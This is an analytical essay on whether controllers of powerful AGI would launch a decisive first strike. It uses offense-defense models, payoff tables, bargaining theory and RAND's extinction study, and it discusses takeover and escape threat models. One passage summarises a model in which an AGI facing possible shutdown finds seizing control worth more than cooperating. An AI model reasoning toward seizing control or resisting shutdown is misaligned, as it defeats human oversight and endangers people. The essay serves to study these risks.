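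Correlation between fronts helps the defenders, because if their failures tend to happen together, there are more cases in which every front holds. This correlation seems likely to be strong, since an attacker whose AI is much more capable than the defenders' would have an advantage on every front. But correlation between layers of defence on the same front hurts the defenders. If each front has two independent layers, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight fronts survive with a probability of 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent. If both layers have the same blind spots, the second adds nothing and the probability falls back to 43 per cent.

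It matters at least as much whether losing on one front means losing the war. A successful cyberattack might black out a country for weeks but leave its army, allies and AGIs intact, whereas a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would leave very little. The calculation should therefore include only fronts on which a single defeat is decisive, and there may be far fewer than eight.

The last row of the table concerns what attackers know. The 43 per cent figure holds only if the attacker can try every front or can tell in advance which one will give way. An attacker with a single attempt and no such knowledge would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. Security specialists sometimes point out that an intruder who must stay hidden through a long operation has to avoid detection at every step. If an operation has ten steps and each carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, the intruder gets through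 unseen only about 35 per cent of the time. Detection helps only if the defenders can still respond, and they may not be able to if the weapon works in minutes.

### Law and trust

Defenders may also have to follow rules that attackers ignore. As otto.barten and Martin point out, a defensive AI that obeys its controllers must also obey the law, because courts can punish those controllers, whether they are people, companies or public bodies. An attacker's AI can break into servers, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate anyone useful to it.

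The limits depend on who runs the defensive AI. A security company can protect its clients' systems but do little outside them. Police can act more widely, but only within their own territory and only after someone has broken a law. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but normally not against its own country's citizens. A security service has more freedom as long as nobody discovers what it does. If an attacker gathered power legally until it was too strong to stop, the police could not act in time. This is especially relevant to obedient AGI, whose owner may have a legal right to run it and may want it to take over.

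Law-abiding defenders also have advantages. They can raise money openly, hire people, speak with authority and work with governments. States also change the rules when they feel threatened, so legal limits probably hinder defenders most when they are private or when nobody has yet recognized the attack.

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) gives several reasons why powerful good AGIs might fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what defence requires. The defenders may run short of resources, and the only defence against some threats may be to prevent the bad AGI from existing. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

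Byrnes sees only drastic alternatives. People could forcibly prevent the creation of all AGIs. They could defend themselves with friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, which humans could no longer correct or switch off. Or they could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He thinks some of these may be technically possible but that people are unlikely to carry them out.

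Byrnes was writing about AGIs that have escaped human control, and his reasons don't all apply equally to obedient ones. Trust is less of a problem, because a government that knows its AGI will follow orders can safely give it more freedom. Other governments still have to trust that government, which may be no easier. But resources become a bigger problem for the defenders, because a hostile state starts with data centres, factories and an army, whereas an escaped AI has to steal its first computers.

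### Why decisive weapons are rare

Russia had a larger army than Ukraine and many possible ways to attack, but it failed to win. This is evidence against the idea that attackers have a decisive advantage because they can always choose the weakest front. Weapons that give attackers a strong advantage seem to be uncommon, and their advantage usually applies to only one part of a war. Germany lost the First World War even though its submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the Atlantic.

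This record is reassuring, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, attackers have usually wanted to own what they attacked. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine, but it cannot conquer the country without unacceptable losses. A controller who wanted to eliminate future rivals, and did not care about keeping their cities or factories, would have more options than most past conquerors had. Second, the historical record is a biased sample. When one side has an overwhelming advantage, the weaker side often gives in or the war ends almost at once, so the long wars people remember tend to be evenly matched.

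### Nuclear weapons as a check on AGI

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AGI would not let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons. His chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) starts from the fact that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects the same to hold against an invader with AGI, which would still risk losing some of its own cities even if its drone swarms won every battle.

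To escape this risk, the attacker would have to disable or intercept nearly every warhead. Fearon's use of "AGI" includes superintelligence, and he gives several reasons why even a superintelligence would struggle to do this.

- It cannot predict a private coin toss, so a general who chose between plans at random would keep at least some element of surprise until the order went out.
- A disarming strike is a one-off operation in which an enormous number of things must go right, and nobody can rehearse it on the real target. Fearon cites Edward Geist's stronger claim that combining the sensor data needed to find every weapon is beyond any possible computer.
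- A brilliant design for a weapon is still only a design. Factories have to produce it and armed forces have to learn to use it, which takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

The victim could also respond at every stage. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks if hackers threatened them, or look for ways to deliver weapons without missiles if an enemy built an excellent missile shield. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, though he suspects nuclear security would then be among the smaller worries.

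He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If one side can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no defence will look adequate. The complaint is fair, but the weakest-front argument requires only one of these imagined powers to be real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it gives a lasting advantage. States that wrongly believed a disarming strike was possible might still act on that belief, though that is a question about incentives rather than about whether attack beats defence.

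According to a commentary from LawAI, the winner of the race to build AGI will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

Fearon's argument is strongest for attempts to conquer nuclear powers. It is weaker for countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and weaker still when the attacker has no cities to lose. Fearon expects AGI's most worrying effect on national security to be that individuals and small groups gain access to weapons of mass destruction.

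### How more investment can help defenders

AGI would give both attackers and defenders more skilled labour, so how extra effort changes the balance between them matters as much as the present balance. The researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued that growing investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple model of hacking shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. Attacker and defender search for them independently, each finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds one that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

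20p(1 − p).

If a system has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p, the attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses. The expected number of these is close to zero when both sides search badly, rises to five when each finds half the flaws, and falls again as both improve. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is about 18 per cent when p is 0.01, 85 per cent when p is 0.1, more than 99 per cent when p is 0.5, and 18 per cent again when p is 0.99. It falls at high p because the defender has already repaired nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

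The model assumes that the supply of flaws is fixed, that defenders are as good as attackers at finding them, and that repairs take effect at once. However, programmers keep writing new software, which can contain new flaws, and many owners install updates late or never. The model also does not apply to every kind of weapon. For example, biologists who understand how a new virus works still cannot quickly make eight billion people immune to it.

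### Hacking

The evidence for a dangerous imbalance varies considerably between forms of conflict. otto.barten and Martin think hacking moderately favours attackers today and biology strongly favours them, while the balance in physical attack depends on the context. They call these ratings speculative.

The best evidence is on hacking. According to Bengio and colleagues, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organizers of a US government competition had planted in real software, and some unintended ones. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of a break-in. Bengio and colleagues also found that AI systems lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. This weakness has shrunk since their February 2026 review. In AISI's July tests, the best closed models usually finished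 the long simulated attack on a company network.

None of this shows that attackers are winning overall. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had increased the total scale or severity of cyberattacks, partly because a rise in reported attacks may reflect better detection. The same skills are also useful for defence. A Google AI agent found a critical flaw in widely used database software, and developers are building agents that find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) includes threat detection and automated security among the defensive uses of AI.

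Whether attack beats defence may depend largely on who gets each new model first. Some developers offer certain products only to vetted organizations, which gives defenders time to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. Open models are several months behind closed ones at hacking, so defenders with early access have roughly that long before anyone can download the same abilities. Large technology companies can do a lot in that time, but operators of critical services may be slower. Attackers can work with tools that often fail, whereas these operators need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they can adopt it, and there is no standard way to provide that assurance.

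### Biology

In biology, attackers have the advantage once they have a weapon, but it is uncertain how much AI helps them get one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Researchers have used AI to generate the complete genome of a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria. In a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

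Besides knowledge, an attacker needs equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures, and some experts think these remain serious obstacles for novices. Uplift studies measure how much AI helps by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Early studies found small effects or none, but their samples were small and the models they tested are now out of date. A more recent study found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for parts of the real work. The law rightly prevents anyone from testing the whole process, so how much AI would help a real attacker will probably remain uncertain.

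To defend against biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, health agencies can watch for unfamiliar diseases, and building owners can reduce the spread of germs through indoor air. Scientists can develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and AI should speed up the design of drugs and vaccines. But a contagious disease keeps spreading while a vaccine is manufactured and distributed.

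Governments can sometimes prevent an attack without stopping other people's AGIs. If a weapon cannot be made without a material or service that few suppliers offer, governments can control access to that instead, as they do with screening. This works until AGI finds a way round the controls or helps someone build an independent supply.

### Physical attack

The evidence is thinnest for drones, robots and other physical weapons. Bengio and colleagues' report has no section on them, though it has sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. AI could improve both drones and the surveillance, interceptors and lasers that stop them, and the balance between attack and defence may depend on how quickly each side can manufacture and deploy its machines. Fearon's point about factories favours defenders, because an attacker would need a large industry to overwhelm a major state,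 and rivals could probably see it being built.

The evidence so far suggests the following answers to the three tests.

| Form of conflict | Does attack beat defence? | Does intelligence beat resources? | Is it cheap or quiet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Probably now, perhaps not once defenders have repaired old software | Often | Both |
| Engineered disease | Yes, if someone can make the pathogen | Partly, since laboratories and materials also matter | Possibly both |
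| Drones and robots | Depends on the situation | Probably not | Neither, on a decisive scale |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, though retaliation deters | No, unless AI can disarm the victim | Neither |

Hacking comes closest to meeting the condition for prevention, but a defeat by hacking is the least likely to be final unless it gives the attacker control of weapons or rival AGIs. Engineered disease may also meet the condition, and a defeat by disease could be final. However, disease would be a poor tool for a hostile controller who wanted to rule people, because it would kill the intended subjects and perhaps the controller too.

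A superintelligence could change these answers. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Herd argued that these defences would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level, so they would provide months or years of safety. The hidden factories in Herd's own scenario would also make it much harder to see the industry that a physical attack requires. Fearon's limits would still apply, since even a superintelligence would have to mine, manufacture and test. Those limits should slow an attempt to conquer the world by force, but they give much less protection against a pathogen, which multiplies by itself once released.

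## Working out when a controller would strike first

Even if AGI gives attackers a decisive advantage in some form of conflict, someone still has to order the attack. Herd expects that someone will, because he thinks the situation resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Whether he is right depends on what each controller wants and what it believes about the others.

### Three games

In the tables below, controllers A and B each choose between keeping the peace and attacking, without knowing what the other will choose. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

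In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each controller would rather rule alone than live in peace with the other.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs both controllers attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

In the assurance game, each controller would rather live in peace than win, perhaps because it does not want to kill anyone.

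| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A controller now does worse by attacking a peaceful rival than by keeping the peace, so peace can last as long as both sides expect it to. But a controller that keeps the peace while its rival attacks still gets the worst payoff. If A thinks B will attack with probability x, A's expected payoff is 4(1 − x) from keeping the peace and 3(1 − x) + x from attacking. A therefore keeps the peace only if x is less than one half.

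A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. AGI controllers could hardly avoid this. A controller that searches common software for flaws can use what it finds to repair its own systems or to break into others', and a rival that notices the search cannot tell which it intends. Each side then has to guess what the other wants. In the next table, A has the preferences of the assurance game and B has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

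| | Hostile B keeps the peace | Hostile B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative A keeps the peace | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Cooperative A attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If controller B is going to attack, controller A should attack too. But A cannot see B's payoffs. If A thinks B is probably hostile, it will attack even when B is cooperative, and B may attack A for the same reason. Two controllers that both prefer peace can therefore end up at war.

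The Prisoner's Dilemma fits controllers that are all hostile, and the assurance game fits cooperative controllers that know one another's preferences. A world with several AGIs would probably contain both hostile and cooperative controllers, and they would have trouble telling which of the others were hostile, so the security dilemma seems the best description overall.

One of Herd's readers objected that people almost never play a Prisoner's Dilemma only once, because a country that attacks has to live with the consequences later. Herd agrees this is true now, but he thinks AGI would bring the situation close to a one-shot game, because the people controlling a powerful AGI could be fairly sure of surviving and prospering if they attacked first.

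### A condition for striking first

Every attack on a peaceful rival succeeds in these tables, whereas a real first strike might fail. Let p be the chance that a strike succeeds and q the chance that some rival strikes if the controller waits. Let W be the value to the controller of winning, L the value of trying and failing, S the value of peace, and D the value of being struck. (S stood for something else in the earlier account of the Prisoner's Dilemma.) A controller that cares only about its expected payoff strikes when

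pW + (1 − p)L > (1 − q)S + qD.

Suppose S is 100, W is 110, L and D are 0, and p is 0.8. A strike is then worth 0.8 × 110 = 88, and waiting is worth 100(1 − q). A controller that felt perfectly safe would wait, because 100 is more than 88, but it would strike once q passed 12 per cent.

This threshold depends heavily on how much the controller values winning and how well its weapons work. In the next table, peace is still worth 100 to the controller and both kinds of defeat are still worth 0.

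| Value of winning | Strike succeeds half the time | Strike succeeds 80% of the time | Strike succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | strikes if q is above 70% | above 52% | above 43% |
| 90 | above 55% | above 28% | above 14.5% |
| 110 | above 45% | above 12% | strikes even if q is 0 |
| 150 | above 25% | strikes even if q is 0 | strikes even if q is 0 |

A controller in the bottom row likes winning much more than peace, but it will not attack for gain alone if the odds are even. A controller in the second row prefers peace, but it will attack with a very reliable weapon if it believes it has a 15 per cent chance of being struck.

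The threshold also depends on the values of the two defeats. If a failed strike brought terrible retaliation, so that L was −50, the threshold in the original example would rise from 12 to 22 per cent. If instead hidden data centres let a controller keep some of what it had after being struck, so that D was 40, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. Backups therefore make a controller both safer and less likely to attack, which should reassure its rivals.

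The condition treats the choice as a single decision, but a controller that waits this year faces the same choice next year. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this repeated risk for an AGI that humans might shut down. At each step the AGI receives a fixed reward, but it discounts each later reward by a further 1 per cent and runs a 1 per cent risk of being shut down permanently. Cooperating is worth about 50 rewards to it. Seizing control is worth 99 rewards minus its losses from the fight, so fighting is the better choice unless those losses would exceed about 49 rewards.

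A human controller who fears a rival's strike faces a similar calculation. Even a small risk can justify an attack that brings heavy losses if the risk never goes away and the controller cares about the distant future. But in Saklakov's model attacks always succeed and conditions never change, so the AGI should attack either immediately or never. In a race between AGI projects, the odds would change from month to month, which would give some controllers reason to wait and others reason to hurry.

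### How numbers and fear add up

If each rival independently has a 2 per cent chance of striking, perhaps through an accident or a change of leader, a controller among n controllers faces

q = 1 − 0.98^(n − 1).

This is 7.8 per cent with five controllers and 14.9 per cent with nine. A controller with a threshold of 12 per cent would strike in a group of eight but not in a group of seven. Adding controllers can therefore start a war even if none of them wanted one.

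Each controller's fear also increases the others'. Suppose each controller thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that any given rival is nervous, with this threshold of 12 per cent. In a group of five, a nervous controller does not strike, so the suspicion makes no difference. In a group of nine, a nervous controller does strike. The chance that any given rival will strike then rises from 2 per cent to about 12, and with eight rivals q comes to 63 per cent. At that level, even a controller that values winning at only 60 would strike. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

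Controllers far behind the frontier could trigger a first strike even if they could not win a conflict themselves. A group with last year's AGI has little hope of disabling the leaders, but it might be able to release a pathogen. If fifty such groups each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, every leader would face a 22 per cent risk that at least one of them would. A leader might then attack the small groups to remove the risk, and the other leaders might wonder whether it would attack them next.

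Another of Herd's readers expected numbers to have the opposite effect. Nearly everyone wants to survive, so an aggressor faces a natural coalition of all the others. A larger coalition reduces the aggressor's advantage and makes it harder to prepare an attack unnoticed.

Under the condition for striking, this reader is right if an attacker has to disable its rivals one by one. Suppose the 0.8 in the example is the chance of disabling four rivals, each independently of the others. The chance of disabling eight is then 0.8², or 0.64, and a strike is worth only about 70. The threshold rises to about 30 per cent, well above the 14.9 per cent risk that a controller faces in a group of nine, so peace holds. More controllers make war likelier only if an attack can disable eight rivals almost as easily as four, which might be possible through a flaw in software that they all use, but not through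 missile strikes on data centres in eight countries.

Herd grants that the nuclear standoff might become more stable as more countries join it, because an attacker could be surer that somebody would retaliate. He expects the number of participants to matter less with AGI, because an attack might be too subtle to provoke retaliation, and someone whose AGI can improve itself and build its own factories no longer needs allies. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, and a larger group would contain more suspects. A controller that could disguise its attack as someone else's could set two rivals against each other.

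### Why a bargain might fail

War is wasteful, so rivals have a strong reason to settle. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would leave each of them 10 worse off, whoever wins. A can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and B can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Any agreement that gives A between 70 and 90, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such agreements exist under very broad conditions, and identified two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

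One is private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rivals do, and it has a reason to exaggerate both. Suppose B wrongly believes that A has only a 50 per cent chance of winning. B then expects 40 from fighting and will give A no more than 60, while A insists on at least 70. A could truthfully claim to be stronger than B thinks, but B would not believe it, because a weaker A would claim the same.

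AI makes this problem worse. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is harder to measure, and that existing assessments are imprecise and often wrong. Hackers might also have compromised one side's systems without its knowledge, so both sides could go into a war expecting to win. In a crisis, leaders would have very little time to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data, some of which might be propaganda from a third party.

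Strength is also harder to prove. A state can parade its missiles without weakening them, but a controller that proves it can break into a rival's computers may reveal the flaw it uses, and the rival will fix it.

Fearon's other cause is the commitment problem, in which a side cannot make a believable promise to keep an agreement that both prefer to war. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, but B's AGI is improving so quickly that A's chance will soon be 20 per cent. B could offer A 75 for ever, which is better for both than fighting now. Once B is stronger, however, it can threaten war and push A down to 30 or less. A can foresee this and expects 70 from fighting today, so it attacks. If the stake is worth 1 and B will overtake A almost immediately, A attacks when

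m₁ − m₂ > a + b,

where m₁ is A's chance of winning now, m₂ is its chance later, a is what a war now would cost A, and b is what a war later would cost B. In the example, A's chance falls by 0.6 and the two costs add up to only 0.2.

On Fearon's account, AGI looks dangerous because rapid AI progress can make m₁ − m₂ larger, and weapons that disable a rival with little destruction make a and b smaller. Nuclear retaliation makes a and b larger. Since m₁ − m₂ can never exceed 1, the whole stake, even the fastest change in power gives A no reason to attack if a + b is greater than 1. The commitment problem is therefore most severe if AGI undermines nuclear deterrence, or between controllers that have no nuclear weapons.

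The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war, private information and commitment problems, to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that they create a significant risk of war and that the commitment problem contributes more of it. This seems right, because better inspection could reduce private information, but a state that accurately knows a rival is about to overtake it is more tempted to attack.

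A university lecture, *The Causes of War*, adds two causes. The rivals may be fighting over something they cannot divide, although sharing control or paying the loser can often solve this. For example, governments that each wanted sole command of the most powerful AI could command it jointly or compensate those that gave up their own. Peace may also be expensive, because each side has to keep paying for weapons and guards. If an armed standoff reduced the value of peace from 100 to 90 in the earlier example, the controller would strike once q passed about 2 per cent instead of 12.

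### Preventive war over AI

A preemptive attacker thinks the enemy is about to attack, while a preventive attacker thinks the enemy will be too strong later. States have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues ask whether they would do so over AI.

The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI, especially if the rival's best systems were clearly improving themselves at an explosive rate. An AI race would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which could already lead to war between the United States and China, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

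They also give several reasons to expect restraint. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers who have never dealt with anything like it may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also unclear whether hackers could destroy a rival's AI programme. Bombing the data centres might do more, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

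How long this restraint would last depends on which reason matters most. Disbelief will probably fade first. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders who believe this have a motive for preventive war that sceptics lack. Nuclear weapons should restrain them for longer, but a government might not see convincing evidence of its rival's lead until that lead was already growing fast. It would then have only months or weeks to decide whether to strike.

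False beliefs can cause a war. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first to build superintelligence could disable every rival easily and at little risk. A leader who accepted this would put p close to 1 and assume that rivals did the same, which would raise q. In the original example, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 is enough to make the controller attack even if it doesn't fear its rivals.

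Instead of a strike, some people who accept the doctrine want a coalition of democracies to stay ahead and use its position to persuade other countries to join an agreement against proliferation. Amadori and colleagues note that these people generally regard China as a serious contender and are not confident that the coalition would win. China might see the coalition's lead as a reason to strike before it was too late, though Rendall and colleagues do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence at present.

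### Other objections to Herd's game

Readers asked Herd how a first strike could win if a pivotal act is too hard. He replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, so people with scruples may put it off until the only options left are even bloodier, or until the worst person with an AGI acts instead.

The condition for striking implies that the most ruthless controller might attack first as weapons improve, because a controller that values winning more needs a lower chance of success. Suppose several controllers have equally good weapons, each sees a 5 per cent chance of being struck, and the other values are as before. A controller that values winning at 150 strikes when its chance of success reaches 63 per cent. One that values winning at 110 waits until its chance is 86 per cent, and one that values winning at 60 never strikes.

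A scrupulous controller could still act first if it was well ahead of the others or had a method that hurt few people. One reader suggested that such a method might be easier to find than Herd assumes, because people use "pivotal act" for two different things. Taking control of the world permanently is a huge undertaking, but preventing anyone else from doing so for the foreseeable future may be much easier. Another reader expected companies not to attempt even that, because interfering with rivals would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business.

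A reader also argued that a hostile controller would be afraid to use the method Herd describes, because anyone clever enough to build such a machine should realize that a superintelligence willing to deceive and kill billions of people might kill its owner too. Herd replied that he would be relieved if ordering an AGI to improve itself were suicidal, but he does not expect it to be. He thinks an obedient AGI would work to stay obedient as it improved.

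Doubts about obedience would still discourage an attack. If the controller in the original example thought it had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AGI during the attempt, its chance of success would fall from 80 to 72 per cent, and its threshold for striking would rise from 12 to about 21 per cent. Better techniques for keeping AI obedient would remove this reason for caution.

Other readers hoped that the machines would prevent a war. Every major controller would have a superhuman adviser, which would presumably explain if it could see that a fight for supremacy was likely to end in disaster and that cooperation would leave everyone better off. Rendall and colleagues mention ways AGI could help with Fearon's two causes. It might be less prone than people to misjudge a rival, it could monitor arms control agreements, and it might allow countries to make commitments they could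 not later break.

Such commitments would be the most valuable of these, because they would protect a country that was about to fall behind, but nobody has shown how to make them. Good advice would be enough to prevent a first strike in an assurance game, where the players attack only out of fear or error. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an obedient adviser could correctly tell a hostile controller that its best option was to strike first.

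## Tracing the routes to extinction

A first strike, or the war that followed it, could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive, so the argument leads to extinction only if something also kills the survivors.

### Catastrophe and extinction

More than eight billion people are alive today, so a disaster that killed 99 per cent of them would leave over 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, and one that killed 99.99 per cent would leave over 800,000. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organization RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 alive, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because people in remote places would cut themselves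 off once they heard what was happening.

A small group of survivors would still be in great danger. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, includes ancient natural cataclysms that might have wiped out humans if they happened now. Scattered survivors without industry would be less able to withstand such an event than today's societies. They might also never rebuild, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe even without extinction. But a forecaster predicting extinction has to explain how the last few thousand people would die.

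### RAND's test

Vermeer led a RAND study of this problem, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable and too widely spread. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human, without considering whether the AI would have a motive to do so.

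Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, too few to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Even if an attacker aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

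The team could neither rule out extinction by engineered pandemics nor establish that it was likely. The main obstacle is again the isolated communities, which an attacker would have to infect or kill in some other way.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The RAND team concluded that this was a true extinction threat and might refute its hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team was unsure what AI would contribute, though. Somebody would have to hide a huge chemical industry and its effects on the atmosphere from the rest of the world.

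In the RAND team's view, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid discovery
- the ability to carry on without human maintainers, since the power stations and data centres it runs on would fail as their staff died.

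The team had a disobedient AI in mind, but an obedient one would start with some of these advantages. Its controller could give it the aim. If the controller were a state or a large company, it would already own factories and laboratories, and could pass off much of the work as ordinary business. It would still be just as hard to carry on without people, at least until robots could run an industrial economy by themselves.

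The RAND study has two important limits. First, it covers three known threats, but a superintelligence might invent others. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes nanoweapons and orbital weapons among the military technologies that AI might improve in the long term. The second limit concerns time. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that an AI that had permanently escaped control would not need to hurry and could complete the extinction whenever it chose. A human controller with a decisive strategic advantage would be in the same position. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against extinction in a single attack while other powers can still resist, but much weaker evidence against extinction after one side has won completely.

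### The vulnerable world hypothesis

RAND asked whether the means of extinction exist. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers what happens if technology keeps providing new ones. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

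Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb. Before physicists worked out what a bomb requires, they could not have known that it would be so hard to make. In a hypothetical case he calls "easy nukes", anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government that learned of this could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but students would have guessed the secret, foreign scientists would have found it independently, and people would have started destroying cities.

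The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. A disaster could meet this definition and still leave nearly seven billion people alive, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction were very unlikely. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

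Easy nukes would be so dangerous because some people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual. Their reasons might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If exactly one in a million did, and controllers of AGI were a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one controller belonged to the group would rise with the number of controllers as follows.

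| Number of controllers | Chance that at least one would destroy civilization if able |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.9% |

Controllers would not be a random sample. The heads of governments and large companies have usually wanted to stay alive and in charge, while someone who wants to commit mass murder has a special reason to download an AGI. Still, the table suggests that the residual matters much more if developers publish an AGI's weights than if only a dozen organizations hold them.

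A weapon's danger depends on both how easy it is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years.

Reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps surprisingly little. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilization is somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Ten thousand attackers would certainly be enough. If persuasion or psychiatry halved their number to 5,000, the chance that there were enough would still be

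log 5,000 / log 10,000 ≈ 92%.

This is in line with Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would remove 5 or 10 per cent of the risk.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that the residual is not a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize many of its members, so limiting totalitarianism would shrink it, and intrusive policing might enlarge it. His central example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A fictional character cannot show how common such radicalization is, but the possibility is a plausible reason not to treat one in a million as a constant.

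Weapons that only large states can build may still be black balls if they give ordinary leaders a strong reason to use them. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were almost impossible to find. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" case in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were easier to destroy from a distance, and nobody could detect a launch. Whoever struck first would have survived fairly unharmed, and mutual fear could have led to all-out war. An AGI that could disable rivals before they responded would give its controllers a similar reason to strike first, even if they were not unusually wicked.

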